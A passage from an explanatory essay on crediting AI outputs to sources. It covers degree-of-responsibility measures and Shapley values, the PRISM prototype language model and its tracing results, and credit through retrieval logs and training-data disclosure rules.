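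Philosophers and computer scientists have a standard counterexample to this kind of reasoning. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote makes no difference. It would be strange to conclude that none of the voters was responsible for the result. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If that number is $k$, the voter's degree of responsibility is

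$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the outcome, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 1,001–0 vote, it is 1/501. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that this measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility. If one document is enough to teach a fact and 1,000 state it, each document's responsibility is 1/1,000. Shapley values would also give each document 1/1,000, but they would give each of the 11 voters 1/11 rather than 1/6.

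A source without a measurable individual effect can still have a small share of the responsibility. Attribution decay is good evidence that no single source was necessary, but the sources may have been necessary together. Dai and Gifford limit their findings to the removal of one source at a time, and Dai acknowledges that there would be no model if every artist withdrew their work. Yavuz adds that a company could be liable for how it trained the model even if nobody can trace a particular image to its sources.

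### Predictions built from prototypes

Another way to handle redundancy is to trace an answer to groups of similar passages. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a language model that does this as part of each prediction. PRISM has up to 16,384 prototypes, which are vectors that represent common patterns in the training text.

PRISM processes its input like an ordinary language model until it reaches the last vector $z$, which determines the next word. It compares $z$ with every prototype and keeps only the most similar ones, 32 in the largest version. The scores for all possible next words are then

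$$Wz=\sum_i a_i\,(Wp_i)+Wr.$$

Here $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is its similarity to $z$, and $W$ converts vectors into word scores. The remainder $r$ is the part of $z$ that the prototypes don't reproduce. During training, extra loss terms pull each prototype towards the vectors of real passages and those vectors towards their nearest prototypes.

In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about fixing broken things "with a little". One prototype raised the score of "bit", as in "a little bit", and another raised the scores of "love", "care" and "effort". A user can look up the training passages closest to each prototype.

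PRISM performs modestly worse than ordinary models. Ley and colleagues compared it with ordinary models of the same size, from 124 million to 1.6 billion weights, trained on the same 10 billion tokens. PRISM's average score on seven standard tests ranged from 2.4 percentage points lower to 0.1 points higher, and its perplexity was worse in every comparison. On one of the two training collections, the largest PRISM model needed 50 billion tokens to match the average score the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. PRISM trained at 97% of the normal speed.

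Tracing is much faster because the program can save a short record of the prototypes that each training passage activates. On a 124-million-weight model trained on children's stories, tracing was 470 times as fast as with EK-FAC. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, though this test used only five queries.

To test whether the prototypes affect the output, the researchers suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content while the model wrote. The average rating for such content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, with almost no change in text quality. This is good evidence that the prototypes influence what the model writes, but not that the passages near a prototype caused it to form or taught the model to use it. Those passages also helped set the rest of the weights, which suppression leaves unchanged. Removing the passages and retraining would settle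 this, but Ley and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Crediting sources anyway

A source can deserve credit even when the answer didn't depend on it. An atlas can deserve a citation for the capital of Poland, for example, even if a thousand other books could have supplied the same fact. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) lists respect for earlier work and helping readers judge whether to trust a statement among the reasons for giving credit.

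In *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Creative Commons, July 2026), Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan argue that AI systems can credit their sources and that the technology doesn't make missing credits inevitable. Their case rests mainly on retrieval. A system that fetches web pages or a user's files can link its statements to passages that support them, which is called corroborative attribution. They acknowledge that these links don't show what caused an answer. They also say that estimates of training data's influence are unreliable for large models, and that an influential training example may carry no information about its author.

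Redundancy is less of a problem for this kind of credit. If 1,000 pages state a fact and the system fetches one, the log identifies that page, even though the system would probably fetch another if that page were deleted. The limited memory models sometimes fell back on a neighbouring record in a similar way. Shapley values are also more practical for retrieved passages than for training data. Five passages have 32 combinations, and testing each one means running the model again rather than retraining it. Hardinges and Bejan report that one service, Index by Parallel, already uses Shapley values to show writers what their content is worth to AI agents.

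But this credits only the sources a system retrieves. For training data, Hardinges and Bejan point to disclosure rules such as the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A developer can use the summary to credit a collection of books or websites without estimating how much the collection affected any answer. But the summary may not name every source, and it gives no basis for dividing payments among authors.
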